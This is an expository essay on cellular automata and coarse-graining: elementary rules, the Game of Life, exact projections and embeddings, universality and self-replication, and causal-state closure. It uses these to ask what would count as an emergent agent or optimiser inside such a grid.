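# Agents and optimisers that emerge from cellular automata: local rules, coarse-graining and the attribution of goals

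## Cellular automata, and what an agent inside one would be

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a small number of states, that all update together at each tick according to one rule. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and the states of the cells near it. John von Neumann and Stanisław Ulam introduced such grids in the 1940s to study self-reproduction. Physicists later took them up because they combine a uniform local law with rich behaviour, as many physical systems do (Israeli and Goldenfeld, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*). Philosophers have used them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012) treats them as a test case for emergence, the appearance of large-scale features that are hard to foresee even for someone who knows the small-scale law completely.

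The large-scale features of interest here are agents and optimisers. John Conway, the mathematician who devised the best-known cellular automaton, thought it probable that a big enough random grid would in time contain intelligent animals that reproduce. To judge whether he was right, we first need to say what in the grid would count as an agent.

### Rules, trajectories and basins

The easiest automata to study consist of a single row of cells, each on (1) or off (0). A cell's next state depends on three cells: its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. In symbols,

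a<sub>n</sub>(t+1) = f[a<sub>n−1</sub>(t), a<sub>n</sub>(t), a<sub>n+1</sub>(t)],

where a<sub>n</sub>(t) is the state of cell n at tick t and f is the local rule. Three two-state cells have 2³ = 8 combinations. The rule has to give an output for each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, the "elementary" cellular automata.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered each rule by listing the eight combinations in order from 111 down to 000, writing the rule's output under each, and reading the row of outputs as a binary number.

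| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Binary 10000000 is 128, and binary 01101110 is 110. Rule 128 turns a cell off unless the cell and both its neighbours are on, so a run of on cells with an off cell at each end loses one cell from each end per tick until none remain. Rule 110 behaves in a far more complex way, although it is almost as simple: an off cell turns on if its right-hand neighbour is on, and an on cell turns off if both its neighbours are on.

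A trajectory is the sequence of whole-grid states that follows from a given starting state. A finite grid has finitely many states, so every trajectory eventually repeats one. Because the rule is deterministic, the trajectory then repeats the same cycle forever. That cycle, which may be a single unchanging state, is an attractor, and its basin is the set of all starting states whose trajectories end up in it.

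Rule 128 on a ring of five cells is a small example of both ideas. The ring has 32 states. The all-on state is its own successor and no other state leads to it, so its basin contains one state. The other 31 states all reach all-off within two ticks. The all-off attractor recovers from a one-cell disturbance in one tick, but flipping any cell of the all-on ring sends it to all-off permanently.

### The Game of Life

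Conway's automaton, the Game of Life, reached the public through a magazine column by Martin Gardner. Its grid is two-dimensional, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, gives the rule in terms of births, survivals and deaths. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Every other cell is off at the next tick.

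Conway chose this rule after long experimentation. He wanted simple patterns to change unpredictably for a considerable time before they vanished, stopped changing or fell into a cycle. The R-pentomino, a pattern of only five cells, takes 1,103 ticks to settle, and has produced six moving fragments by then.

Four standard patterns recur in discussions of agency. Two of them stand still:

```
Block      Eater

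# #        # # . .
# #        # . # .
           . . # .
           . . # #
```

Each cell of the block has three on neighbours and so stays on, while no off cell beside it has more than two, so no new cells turn on. The eater is also stable if left alone. It is named for destroying a glider that hits it along a suitable path. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) relays a description of the collision, which takes four ticks. A bridge of on cells forms between the two patterns and then dies of overcrowding, removing part of each. The missing part of the eater fills in again, and the rest of the glider disappears.

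The glider is a five-cell pattern that reappears every four ticks, one cell further down and one cell further right:

```
Tick 0     Tick 1     Tick 2     Tick 3     Tick 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

No influence can cross the grid faster than one cell per tick, a limit that Life enthusiasts call the speed of light. The glider travels at a quarter of that speed.

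A glider gun stays in place and sends out gliders at regular intervals. Conway had conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and he offered $50 to whoever settled the question by the end of 1970. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Bill Gosper won the money that November with a gun that emits a glider every 30 ticks.

### Universality, undecidability and states without a past

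Streams of gliders can carry bits, so Life can work as a computer. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape. An automaton is universal if, given a suitable starting state, it can reproduce the working of any Turing machine and so run any program. The proof that Life is universal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, consists of finding patterns that act as memory, wires, a clock and logic gates. Paul Rendell later built a Turing machine in Life.

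Rule 110, which updates a single row of cells using a table of eight entries, is also universal. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives an explicit procedure for turning a Turing machine and its tape into a starting row. The row has a central pattern with an endlessly repeating pattern on either side.

Because these automata are universal, some questions about their future are undecidable. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Cook's recipe produces a row in which the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the Turing machine halts, so no algorithm can determine, for every such starting row, whether the sequence will appear. Nor can any algorithm determine, for every Life pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Particular cases may be easy (a block lasts for ever), but running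 the grid is guaranteed to give an answer only if the event in question happens.

Working backwards from a state to its predecessor is hard too, and some states, called Gardens of Eden, have no predecessor, so they can occur only as starting states. The pattern 101 is a small example in Rule 128. For both outer cells to be on, five cells in a row must have been on one tick earlier, but then the middle cell would be on as well. According to *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (2022), the first known example in Life was a much larger pattern of 33 by 9 cells, with 226 of them on, which Roger Banks discovered in 1971.

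Salo and Törmä (2023) proved in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that no algorithm can tell, for every pattern that repeats periodically across the infinite Life grid, whether it has a predecessor. An algorithm does exist for finite patches, but they showed that the problem is coNP-complete, so there is very probably no fast one. No would-be agent in Life, however elaborate, can bring about a state that has no predecessor.

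### Chance, information and utility

Attempts to define agents also use ideas from probability and decision theory. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A deterministic automaton is a special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

Rule 128 gives a less trivial chain if a separate fair coin toss sets the starting state of each cell in an endless row. If a given cell is on now, it will be on at the next tick with probability 1/4, because two further cells, one on each side, must both have started on. If it is off, it stays off. The cell's earlier history does not change these probabilities, so its state over time is a Markov chain. With other rules, a cell's earlier history can improve the forecast, and then the single cell is not a Markov chain.

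Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, since one can usually guess the result. Mutual information measures how much two quantities reveal about each other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes down the result. A reliable note shares 1 bit with the coin. If the writer makes a mistake one time in ten, the note shares about 0.53 bits, and a note about some other coin shares none. On a grid, the coin and the note might be two neighbouring regions, or one region at two different ticks.

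A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In decision theory, an ideal agent chooses the action with the greatest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome given the action. In Life, the utility could be the number of on cells, or it could be 1 if the grid contains a block and 0 otherwise. Both are valid utility functions, and Conway's rule provides no basis for choosing between them.

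### What the rule leaves out

Conway's rule concerns only a cell and its eight neighbours. An agent in the grid would need three things that the rule doesn't specify. The first is a coarse-graining, a many-to-one map from states of the cells to larger-scale states, where the larger-scale states follow a law of their own, at least approximately. The second is behaviour that optimises, which roughly means that it brings about a small set of outcomes from many different starting points, despite disturbances. The third is a boundary, a principled way to determine which cells belong to the agent at a given tick and which belong to its surroundings. An observer may be able to recover all three from the dynamics, or may first have to decide what the supposed agent is for.

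Even a glider's boundary is hard to define. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* starts with a spatial definition: a non-empty pattern in a 3 by 3 square that recurs every four ticks, shifted one cell diagonally. Of the 512 possible patterns, 16 qualify. But the definition works only against an empty background, because the on cells make the right transitions only if the cells around them are off. The paper therefore includes those off cells in the glider, which is a reasonable choice but still one that needs defending.

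Dennett observes that nothing moves at the level of cells, since each cell has a fixed place and only switches on or off. The moving glider belongs to a higher-level description with its own generalisations, which hold as long as no debris gets in the way. We can use them to predict, without updating a single cell, that this glider will be a hundred cells further down and a hundred further right after 400 ticks.

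It is correct to say that the glider is heading south-east, but the sentence can mean two things. It may only report a velocity, as when we say that a stone is falling. Or it may attribute a goal, meaning that the glider is trying to go south-east, and then we would expect it to have some tendency to get back on course after a knock. The two readings predict the same behaviour in an empty grid and differ only when something disturbs the glider.

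*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* supplies the disturbances, although it was written to illustrate a theory of self-producing systems, not to look for goals. For each of the glider's two basic shapes, it tries all of the roughly 16.8 million possible settings of the 24 cells just outside the glider's boundary. The glider fails to survive in 99.57 per cent of cases for one shape and 99.87 per cent for the other. Some of the surviving gliders come out on a different diagonal and, in an otherwise empty grid, follow it as steadily as they followed the old one; nothing in the pattern favours south-east over the other three directions.

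That is strong evidence against heading south-east as a goal. It is weaker evidence about other goals, such as staying in one piece, because across all possible settings of the 24 cells, on average half are on, which is much denser debris than a glider would meet in a grid that has settled down. It is also always possible to write a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the glider does and 0 to everything else, but by that standard both the glider and the block are perfect optimisers.

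The eater is harder to dismiss because it recovers its shape after some collisions. Dennett goes much further and imagines a vast Life pattern that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move without calculating trillions of cells by treating it as a player who wants to win, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. Attributing a goal helps a great deal in predicting the chess player, but not the glider. It is much less clear where between the two it starts to help, and whether anyone could find that point without first guessing the goal.

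## When a block of cells obeys a rule of its own

We can divide a row of cells into blocks and label each block, but the labels give a useful higher-level description only if they follow a law of their own. Usually they don't, because two blocks with the same label later behave differently due to some detail the label omits. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched the 256 elementary rules for exceptions that meet a strict standard: the labels themselves form a cellular automaton, so the current labels determine later ones without error from every starting state.

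### The commutation condition

Call the base automaton A and the higher-level one B, with update rules f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub>. A projection P turns each supercell, a block of N neighbouring cells in A, into one cell of B. Then B is a coarse-graining of A if

P(f<sub>A</sub><sup>T</sup>(a)) = f<sub>B</sub>(P(a)) for every starting row a,

where f<sub>A</sub><sup>T</sup> means T ticks of the base rule. On the left, A runs for T ticks and then P labels the result. On the right, P labels the starting row and then B runs for one tick. If the two routes always lead to the same labels, they also agree after any number of further steps, so someone who cares only about the labels can forget the cells and run B. P has to be many-to-one, since otherwise B would just be A in a different notation.

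Israeli and Goldenfeld set T equal to N. Influence travels at most one cell per tick, so the state of a block after N ticks depends only on the block itself and the blocks on either side, 3N cells in all. Running A for N ticks on every possible string of 3N cells therefore gives a complete table of what each block becomes. Write F for this table. It has lost no information yet; the loss comes when P gives several block states the same label. That is legitimate only if

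P(F(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = P(F(y₁, y₂, y₃)) whenever P(x₁) = P(y₁), P(x₂) = P(y₂) and P(x₃) = P(y₃).

If two sets of three blocks have the same labels now, their middle blocks must have the same label N ticks later. Otherwise f<sub>B</sub> would need two different outputs for one input.

There are a great many projections to try, and each must pass many checks. The table gives both numbers for projections onto two labels. It leaves out the two projections that give every block the same label, because they always pass but carry no information about the blocks.

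| Cells per block (N) | Block states | Projections | Strings of 3N cells to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 254 | 512 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,534 | 4,096 |
| 7 | 128 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2,097,152 |

### Rules 128 and 146

Under rule 128, a cell is on at the next tick only if it and both its neighbours are on now. Suppose we divide the row into pairs and number the cells of three neighbouring pairs from 1 to 6. After two ticks, cell 3 is on only if cells 1 to 5 all started on, and cell 4 is on only if cells 2 to 6 did. If we call a pair "on" when both its cells are on, and "off" otherwise, the middle pair ends up on exactly when all six cells started on, that is, when all three pairs started on. The pairs therefore follow rule 128 themselves, updating once every two ticks.

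The result fails under a slightly different labelling. Suppose a pair counts as on if at least one of its cells is on. Then 11 11 10 and 10 10 10 are both labelled on, on, on. But after two ticks the middle pair is 10 in the first case and 00 in the second, so the labels no longer match. Of the 14 projections available for pairs, 12 fail in a similar way. The two that work are the original projection and the same projection with its labels exchanged, which gives rule 254.

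Rule 146 is harder to predict, and its rows look random. A cell is on at the next tick only if it and its two neighbours now read 111, 100 or 001. Israeli and Goldenfeld cut the row into blocks of three and label a block on only if all three of its cells are on. Five cells at the previous tick determine the states of three adjacent cells. For all three to be on, each of the three overlapping triples in those five must have been 111, 100 or 001.

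- If the left-hand triple is 111, the next one starts with 11 and must also be 111, and so must the last. All five cells are on.
- If it is 100, the next one starts with 00 and must be 001. The last then starts with 01, and no permitted triple does.
- If it is 001, the next one already starts with 01.

The only predecessor of three on cells is therefore five on cells. By the same reasoning the five need seven before them, and the seven need nine:

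```
Tick 0    # # # | # # # | # # #
Tick 1    ? # # | # # # | # # ?
Tick 2    ? ? # | # # # | # ? ?
Tick 3    ? ? ? | # # # | ? ? ?
```

Under rule 146, which looks random, a block is all on after three ticks exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all on at the start. If each all-on block is treated as a single on cell and every other block as an off cell, the blocks follow rule 128, with one step for every three ticks of rule 146.

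The same kind of label would not have worked for blocks of two, because 1001 also produces two on cells. The string 100001 becomes 1001 and then 11, although none of its three pairs was all on. The string 000000 has the same labels but stays off.

The result is exact, but the higher-level row is soon almost empty, while the cells underneath are as active as ever. If a fair coin toss sets each starting cell, one block in 8 is on at the start, one in 512 after three ticks and one in 32,768 after six.

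### Details that die out and details that persist

Some of the details that a projection discards would soon have disappeared anyway. Israeli and Goldenfeld call a detail irrelevant if replacing one merged block state with another leaves every cell of the resulting block in the table F unchanged, not just the block's label. A difference can die out this way in Life. If one grid starts with an eater alone, and another with an eater and a glider on a path that the eater survives, the two grids are identical after the collision.

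A detail that the projection drops is relevant if it continues to affect the cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one small segment of a rule 146 row with another that had the same label. The difference spread through the row without limit, yet no label ever changed. By their definition, even the map from rule 128 to itself discards relevant detail. The strings 11 11 10 and 11 11 00 have the same labels but lead to different middle pairs, 10 and 00, because the labels record the end of a run only to the nearest pair.

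If a projection discards only irrelevant details, B reproduces all of A's long-run behaviour and is just as complex. Going from a chaotic rule to a simple one means discarding details that still matter at the lower level, so somebody must choose which. Weeks (2010), in *Neutral Emergence and Coarse Graining Cellular Automata*, gives an example where this choice makes a large difference. Under rule 140, a run of on cells loses its right-hand cell at every tick until only the left-hand cell remains, and that cell stays on for ever. If we label each pair of cells by whether both are on, we get rule 136, which captures the decay, as every finite run shrinks to nothing. If we label each pair by whether it reads 01, which picks out some of the left-hand ends, we get rule 204, which captures what survives the decay, as nothing ever changes.

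Weeks concludes that no higher-level description is the correct one, though some are more useful than others. Israeli and Goldenfeld's view is a little different. They hold that the dynamics determine which projections are valid, and that we choose among the valid ones according to our interests. I think their version is better supported, because 12 of the 14 projections of rule 128 onto pairs fail regardless of anyone's interests.

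### What the searches found

For blocks of up to four cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every projection onto two labels. They also tried merging two block states, then making any further mergers this forced until the condition held. Repeating this method from every possible starting pair is guaranteed to find a coarse-graining for that block size if one exists, although B may need far more than two states.

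Together the searches found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or on and off exchanged. None of the maps between elementary rules led from a simple rule to a complex one, so the maps also partially rank the rules by complexity.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the rules map to automata that discard very little. Rule 110 is the important case, because parts of its future are undecidable. With blocks of six cells, it maps to an automaton with 63 states, compared with 64 for a lossless version. Larger blocks allow more states to be eliminated. With blocks of twelve, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 states, but it still takes about 11.5 bits to specify one of the remaining 2,965, compared with 12 bits for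 the cells themselves.

Rule 110 also maps to rule 0, which turns every cell off. The pattern 01010 has no predecessor under rule 110, so if we label a block of five cells on when it is 01010 and off otherwise, every label is off from the first step onwards. The condition holds exactly, but the labels don't help predict what the row will do.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a better example of an undecidable automaton with a predictable higher level. They found one in Albert and Culik's 14-state universal automaton. Its rule table leaves some entries unspecified, and if these entries keep the cell's current state, pairs of cells map to a four-state automaton that records three kinds of lasting structure. This coarser automaton is more informative than rule 0, but its cells never change.

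In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the shorter of their two papers, Israeli and Goldenfeld also construct an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. Ignoring the letters leaves a predictable system. This proves that a non-trivial map of this kind can exist, but the map only separates two systems that were already independent, and it would miss any agent in the letters.

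Rule 184 gives a more useful higher level. It models one-lane traffic, with each on cell as a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld label each pair of cells by whether it holds no cars, one or two, and the labels follow a three-state rule. The labels show stretches of empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams. Although cars never move backwards, a jam can drift backwards as cars leave its front and join its rear.

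Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven. There are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible projections at that size, too many to try, so their program builds a projection one block state at a time and abandons it at the first contradiction. Suppose the program is trying to map rule 196 to rule 192 using pairs, and has tentatively labelled 00 off and 01 on. Under rule 196, the middle pair of 00 01 00 is still 01 after two ticks, so its label is still on. But rule 192 turns the middle cell of off, on, off to off. This contradiction rules out all four projections that begin with those two labels. The program also fills in any label that its earlier choices force. For blocks of four, it needed about 80 million comparisons, compared with nearly 17 billion for trying every projection.

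The search found 56 new coarse-grainings, all of which first appear with blocks of five or six cells and none with blocks of seven. Most of them preserve little. Of the 56, 32 lead to rule 0 or rule 255, counted as one target. Another 12 lead to rule 204, which never changes anything, and eight lead to rules that flip every cell or shift the whole row sideways. Only four lead to rules in which the next state of a higher-level cell depends on more than one cell.

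Song and Grochow found no coarse-graining up to N = 7 for 20 rules, the original 16 plus four more. They presume that the four can be coarse-grained with larger blocks. Another possible explanation is that they searched only for elementary targets, while Israeli and Goldenfeld also accepted automata with more than two states.

Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, had already devised a faster search for a related question, whether a rule has any coarse-graining, whatever the target. They found that rules with a coarse-graining increasingly outnumber the "irreducible" ones as the blocks get larger. Their search can't show that the remaining rules are irreducible at every block size, because a coarse-graining might turn up at a size they didn't search. Song and Grochow still list the status of the 16 as an open question, although they cite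 a later paper whose title, *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found* (2015), suggests a definite answer. They also regard it as an open question how to prove that no coarse-graining exists at any block size.

### Are large-scale rules almost always simple?

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that the 16 resisted only for want of computing power, and that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, here divided by the length of the object. An elementary rule takes 8 bits to write down. Its table F for blocks of four takes 16,384 bits, yet a short program can generate the whole table from the original 8 bits by running the rule. For a base rule with S states per cell, the ratio is at most about

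N<sup>−1</sup> S<sup>3(1−N)</sup>,

which falls towards zero as N grows. The table for large blocks is thus enormous but highly regular, and they conjecture that this regularity is what lets so many projections succeed.

The evidence is numerical, and there is no proof. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules map to another elementary rule. Among four-state automata picked at random, only about one in 16 million has a valid projection onto two states. The tables that come from elementary rules are therefore certainly special, but it is harder to say whether their regularity alone explains this.

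One experiment tested 10,000 random rules for each setting to see whether some block state could never occur after the first N ticks. The proportion of rules with such a missing block approached 100 per cent as N grew. Any such rule maps to rule 0, by the same trick used for 01010. This is good evidence that nearly all automata have a coarse-graining in the formal sense, though it is the near-empty one.

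It is also no evidence about the 16 holdouts, because none of them ever has a missing block. Under rule 30, a cell's next state is its left neighbour's present state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on. We can therefore construct a predecessor for any finite row by choosing the predecessor's two rightmost cells freely and working out the others from right to left. The same construction works for all 16 rules, in one direction or the other, because in each rule flipping a particular outer neighbour always flips the output. Song and Grochow show that a non-trivial map to rule 0 exists only if some block is missing, so these rules have no such map at any block size.

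In a further experiment, Israeli and Goldenfeld generated random automata whose tables had limited Kolmogorov complexity and tried to project them onto two states. They allowed only projections that gave each label to half the states, which avoids the problem of near-empty maps. The success rate again approached 100 per cent as complexity fell. But these tables were regular in a particular way, since a short random function had filled in each bit from the few bits before it. The tables F of rule 30 are also extremely regular, with a ratio below one in a million at N = 7, yet the search at that size found no elementary target.

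A rule with a short description can still produce complex behaviour, as rule 110 does. Israeli and Goldenfeld report that many of the automata they managed to project behave in a complex way. Their argument makes it plausible that large blocks usually obey some exact law, but it doesn't guarantee that the law describes anything we would want to know.

The success rate also depends on being free to choose any projection, and physicists often have a particular one in mind, such as counting particles. In *Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata*, Costa and De Melo tried this on lattice gases, automata whose cells hold moving particles. They found it difficult to keep the dynamics deterministic after coarse-graining.

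### Embedding one automaton in another

We can also get large blocks of one automaton to obey the rule of another by choosing one block to represent each state of the automaton we want to simulate, and filling the starting grid with only those blocks. We then don't need to label every possible block.

Rule 146 is again an example. Suppose a row is made only of the pairs 00, which stands for off, and 10, which stands for on. The second cell of every pair is then off. At the next tick, each second cell turns on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on, and every first cell is off. One tick later, only first cells can be on again. A pair is now 10 if exactly one of the pairs beside it was 10 two ticks earlier, and 00 otherwise. The pairs therefore follow rule 90, which turns a cell on when exactly one of its two neighbours is on.

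A single misplaced cell spoils the simulation:

```
           As prepared         One extra cell on

Tick 0     00 00 10 00 00      00 00 11 00 00
Tick 2     00 10 00 10 00      00 10 11 01 00
```

The pairs 11 and 01 don't stand for anything, and after two ticks the row has two such pairs instead of one. The projection to rule 128, by contrast, holds exactly for both rows, but it shows none of the computation in a row prepared for rule 90. Three neighbouring cells are never all on in such a row, so the projected grid stays empty for ever.

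Delorme, Mazoyer and colleagues (2010), in *Bulking II*, define both relations precisely. Let G be the update of the whole grid in the large automaton and g the update in the small one. An embedding is a map i that gives each state of the small automaton its own state in the large one, with

i(g(x)) = G(i(x)) for every row x of the small automaton.

A projection is a map s that takes the states of the large automaton onto those of the small one, with

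s(G(y)) = g(s(y)) for every row y of the large automaton.

The equations look almost alike but apply to different rows. Delorme and colleagues point out that an embedding constrains the large automaton only on the chosen rows, whereas a projection constrains it on all rows.

"Bulking" means comparing automata after a change of scale. We can group several cells into one, treat several ticks as one, and shift the grid by a fixed amount at each step. The shift can make a moving pattern appear stationary. For example, a lone south-east glider in Life stands still if we look once every four ticks and move our frame one cell down and one cell right each time.

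*Intrinsically Universal Cellular Automata* (2009) defines an automaton as intrinsically universal if it can be rescaled to embed any given automaton. Life has this property for two-dimensional automata. Its enthusiasts build metacells, which are giant square patterns that each act as one cell of another automaton, or of Life itself. Each metacell has an "on" form and an "off" form. It detects the forms of the metacells around it and, after a fixed number of ticks, takes the form that the simulated rule requires.

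*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) calls an automaton locally universal if a bounded but expandable region of it can work as a universal computer, and globally universal if it can simulate every automaton of the same or lower dimension, cell for cell. Every globally universal automaton is also locally universal. The converse is false, because some reversible automata, whose past can always be recovered from their present, are locally universal but can't globally simulate irreversible ones.

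The difference matters for Conway's reproducing animals because, as Cotler and colleagues proved, global universality guarantees that some patterns both compute and copy themselves, while local universality does not. Their counterexample is a one-dimensional automaton containing mobile computing heads. Each head marks the cells it leaves, and any head that meets another head, or a cell that another head has marked, stops permanently. A single head can still carry out any computation, but the heads can't pass information to one another, and no non-trivial pattern can copy itself. Life is universal in both senses, so it allows self-replication. Nobody knows whether rule 110, which is locally universal, allows it too.

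Cotler and colleagues also require the translation into and out of the grid to be simpler than the computation we credit to the grid. Otherwise the translation itself may be performing the computation. If a decoder could contain a chess program, a pattern that only counted ticks would qualify as a chess player. Anyone who claims to have found an agent in a grid should show that their translation meets the same requirement.

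### Which of the two an agent would need

Embedding settles whether Life could contain agents, or at least reduces that to an easier question, because Life can run a two-dimensional automaton whose rule was chosen to make agents as easy to build as possible. But it tells us little about whether such an agent would survive outside carefully prepared surroundings. *On Local Symmetries And Universality In Cellular Autmata (2009)* calls the set of starting states on which a simulation works its support. For metacells the support is tiny, because only two of the 2^(m²) possible patterns in an m by m square are valid starting forms, and every square in the grid has to hold one of them. A glider from outside is enough to break the conditions under which the embedding is known to hold. A designer might add defences, such as rows of eaters, but the definition of an embedding doesn't require any, and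 the defences would be what made the thing agent-like.

An exact projection can't break in this way, because its law covers every state, including those with debris. An agent needs similar robustness, since coping with disturbances is part of what we mean by agency. But exact projections usually achieve this generality by discarding almost all the information in the original grid. They also apply the same labels everywhere, so the result is a new grid with a new rule. We still have to find the agent in that grid, just as we have to pick out a jam from the labels of rule 184.

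Weeks runs into this problem when describing gliders as objects. An observer can easily scan the grid for squares that contain a glider and an empty border, follow each one from tick to tick, and predict where it will go next. But this method gives no general rule for what happens when objects meet, so predicting the outcome requires either a huge catalogue of collisions or going back to the individual cells.

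The most promising course is to combine the two relations by restricting attention to a set of states that the dynamics never leave and projecting only those. Delorme and colleagues call this mixed simulation when the restriction is to certain cell or block states. A looser version fits the glider well. Here the set contains every state of Life with one south-east glider and nothing else. Conway's rule never leads out of this set, and if we record only the glider's position every four ticks, that position follows a rule of its own. The set for an agent would have to be much larger and include most of what might happen to the agent.

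No set of that kind is likely to be perfectly sealed, since some rare piece of debris will always get through. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, relax the condition to allow for this. Their partial coarse-grainings leave part of the mapping undefined and can make mistakes, but Weeks reports that some capture significantly more of a rule's behaviour than any exact coarse-graining does. Allowing mistakes means we need to measure how well a higher level's current state predicts its future states, which requires probabilities.

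## Higher-level processes that predict themselves

A deterministic automaton looks random to anyone who sees only part of the grid or doesn't know its exact starting state, and some automata have probabilistic rules. In these cases the current labels can't determine the later ones. At most, they can give the same probabilities for later labels as full knowledge of the cells would.

### Merging the states of a Markov chain

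The condition is easiest to see in a small Markov chain, such as this one with three states. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next state.

| From | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose we treat a and b as one macrostate, "the pair". The chain leaves the pair with probability 0.3 from either state, so knowing which of the two it is in doesn't improve the forecast. From c, it enters the pair with probability 0.4. The pair and c therefore form a two-state Markov chain whose transition matrix has rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6).

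A chain is lumpable for a given grouping if, for any macrostates A and B, all the states in A have the same total probability of moving into B:

Σ<sub>j in B</sub> p(j | i) = Σ<sub>j in B</sub> p(j | i′) for all i and i′ in A.

If every probability is 0 or 1, this is the exact condition for automata again, applied to a single tick.

This no longer holds if b's probability of moving to c drops slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2, and its probability of staying put rises to 0.7 to compensate. The chain now leaves the pair with probability 0.3 from a but 0.2 from b, so the history of the labels starts to matter. A chain that has just arrived from c is equally likely to be in a or b, so it leaves at the next tick with probability 0.25. If it is still in the pair one tick later, it is more likely to be in b, and the probability of leaving drops to 0.24. That probability keeps falling towards 0.227 for as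 long as the chain stays in the pair.

The failure is slight, since knowing the exact state gives at most about 0.01 bits more information about the next label than knowing the labels since the last c.

### Causal states

Many processes aren't Markov chains, so we need a way to find out how much of their past matters. Computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues developed, sorts pasts by the forecasts they support. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

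p(future | past) = p(future | past′) for futures of every length.

A process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine) consists of its causal states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the symbol that appears with each move. It is the smallest model that predicts as well as the complete history does. A series of fair coin tosses has one causal state, because past tosses don't improve the forecast. The three-state chain has three, because no two of its rows are the same.

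The glider is a less obvious case. Suppose we record only how the 3 by 3 square around a lone glider moves. The square moves one cell down, stays for a tick, moves one cell right, stays for a tick, and then repeats the cycle. After "stays", the next move may be down or right, depending on the entry before it. For example, "down, stays" always leads to "right". The last two entries are therefore enough to predict the next one perfectly, but the latest entry alone is not. This gives the record four causal states, although it contains only three different entries.

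### A second machine for the same labels

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use causal states to ask when a higher-level process is self-contained, as software is. When a program adds two numbers, for example, the result depends on the numbers and not on the details of the transistors.

Let X be the base process and Z the process of labels. We can build an ε-machine for each. Rosas and colleagues add a υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which groups together pasts of X that lead to the same forecast for Z. It keeps only the base-level distinctions that affect the forecast of the labels.

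In the original three-state chain, a and b give identical forecasts for the labels, so the υ-machine and the ε-machine of the labels both have two states, the pair and c. In the altered chain, a and b lead to different forecasts, so the υ-machine has three states. The ε-machine of the labels has infinitely many, one for c and one for each possible number of ticks since the chain entered the pair. It still predicts less well than the υ-machine, because an observer who sees only the labels doesn't know whether the chain is in a or b, and counting the ticks only partly makes up for this.

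### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues define three senses in which the higher level can be closed.

- Informational closure means that the past of Z carries as much information about the future of Z as the past of X does: I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z), for futures of every length.
- Causal closure means that the ε-machine and the υ-machine of Z have the same states.
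- Computational closure means that we can obtain the causal states of Z by merging causal states of X.

A higher-level process can be a Markov chain without being informationally closed. One example is a single cell under rule 128, in a row that starts from fair coin tosses. When the cell is on, its own history gives only a 1/4 chance that it stays on, but the current states of its two neighbours settle whether it will, adding 0.81 bits of information about its next state.

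The first theorem states that informational and causal closure are equivalent, even though informational closure compares amounts of information and causal closure compares the structure of two machines. The argument relies on both machines being as coarse as possible. The υ-machine is the coarsest grouping of base-level pasts that predicts the labels as well as the base does. If the causal states of Z predict the labels equally well, each state of the υ-machine must be one of those causal states or a merger of several. But the causal states are already the coarsest grouping of label histories that predicts this well, so none of them can be merged, and the two machines coincide.

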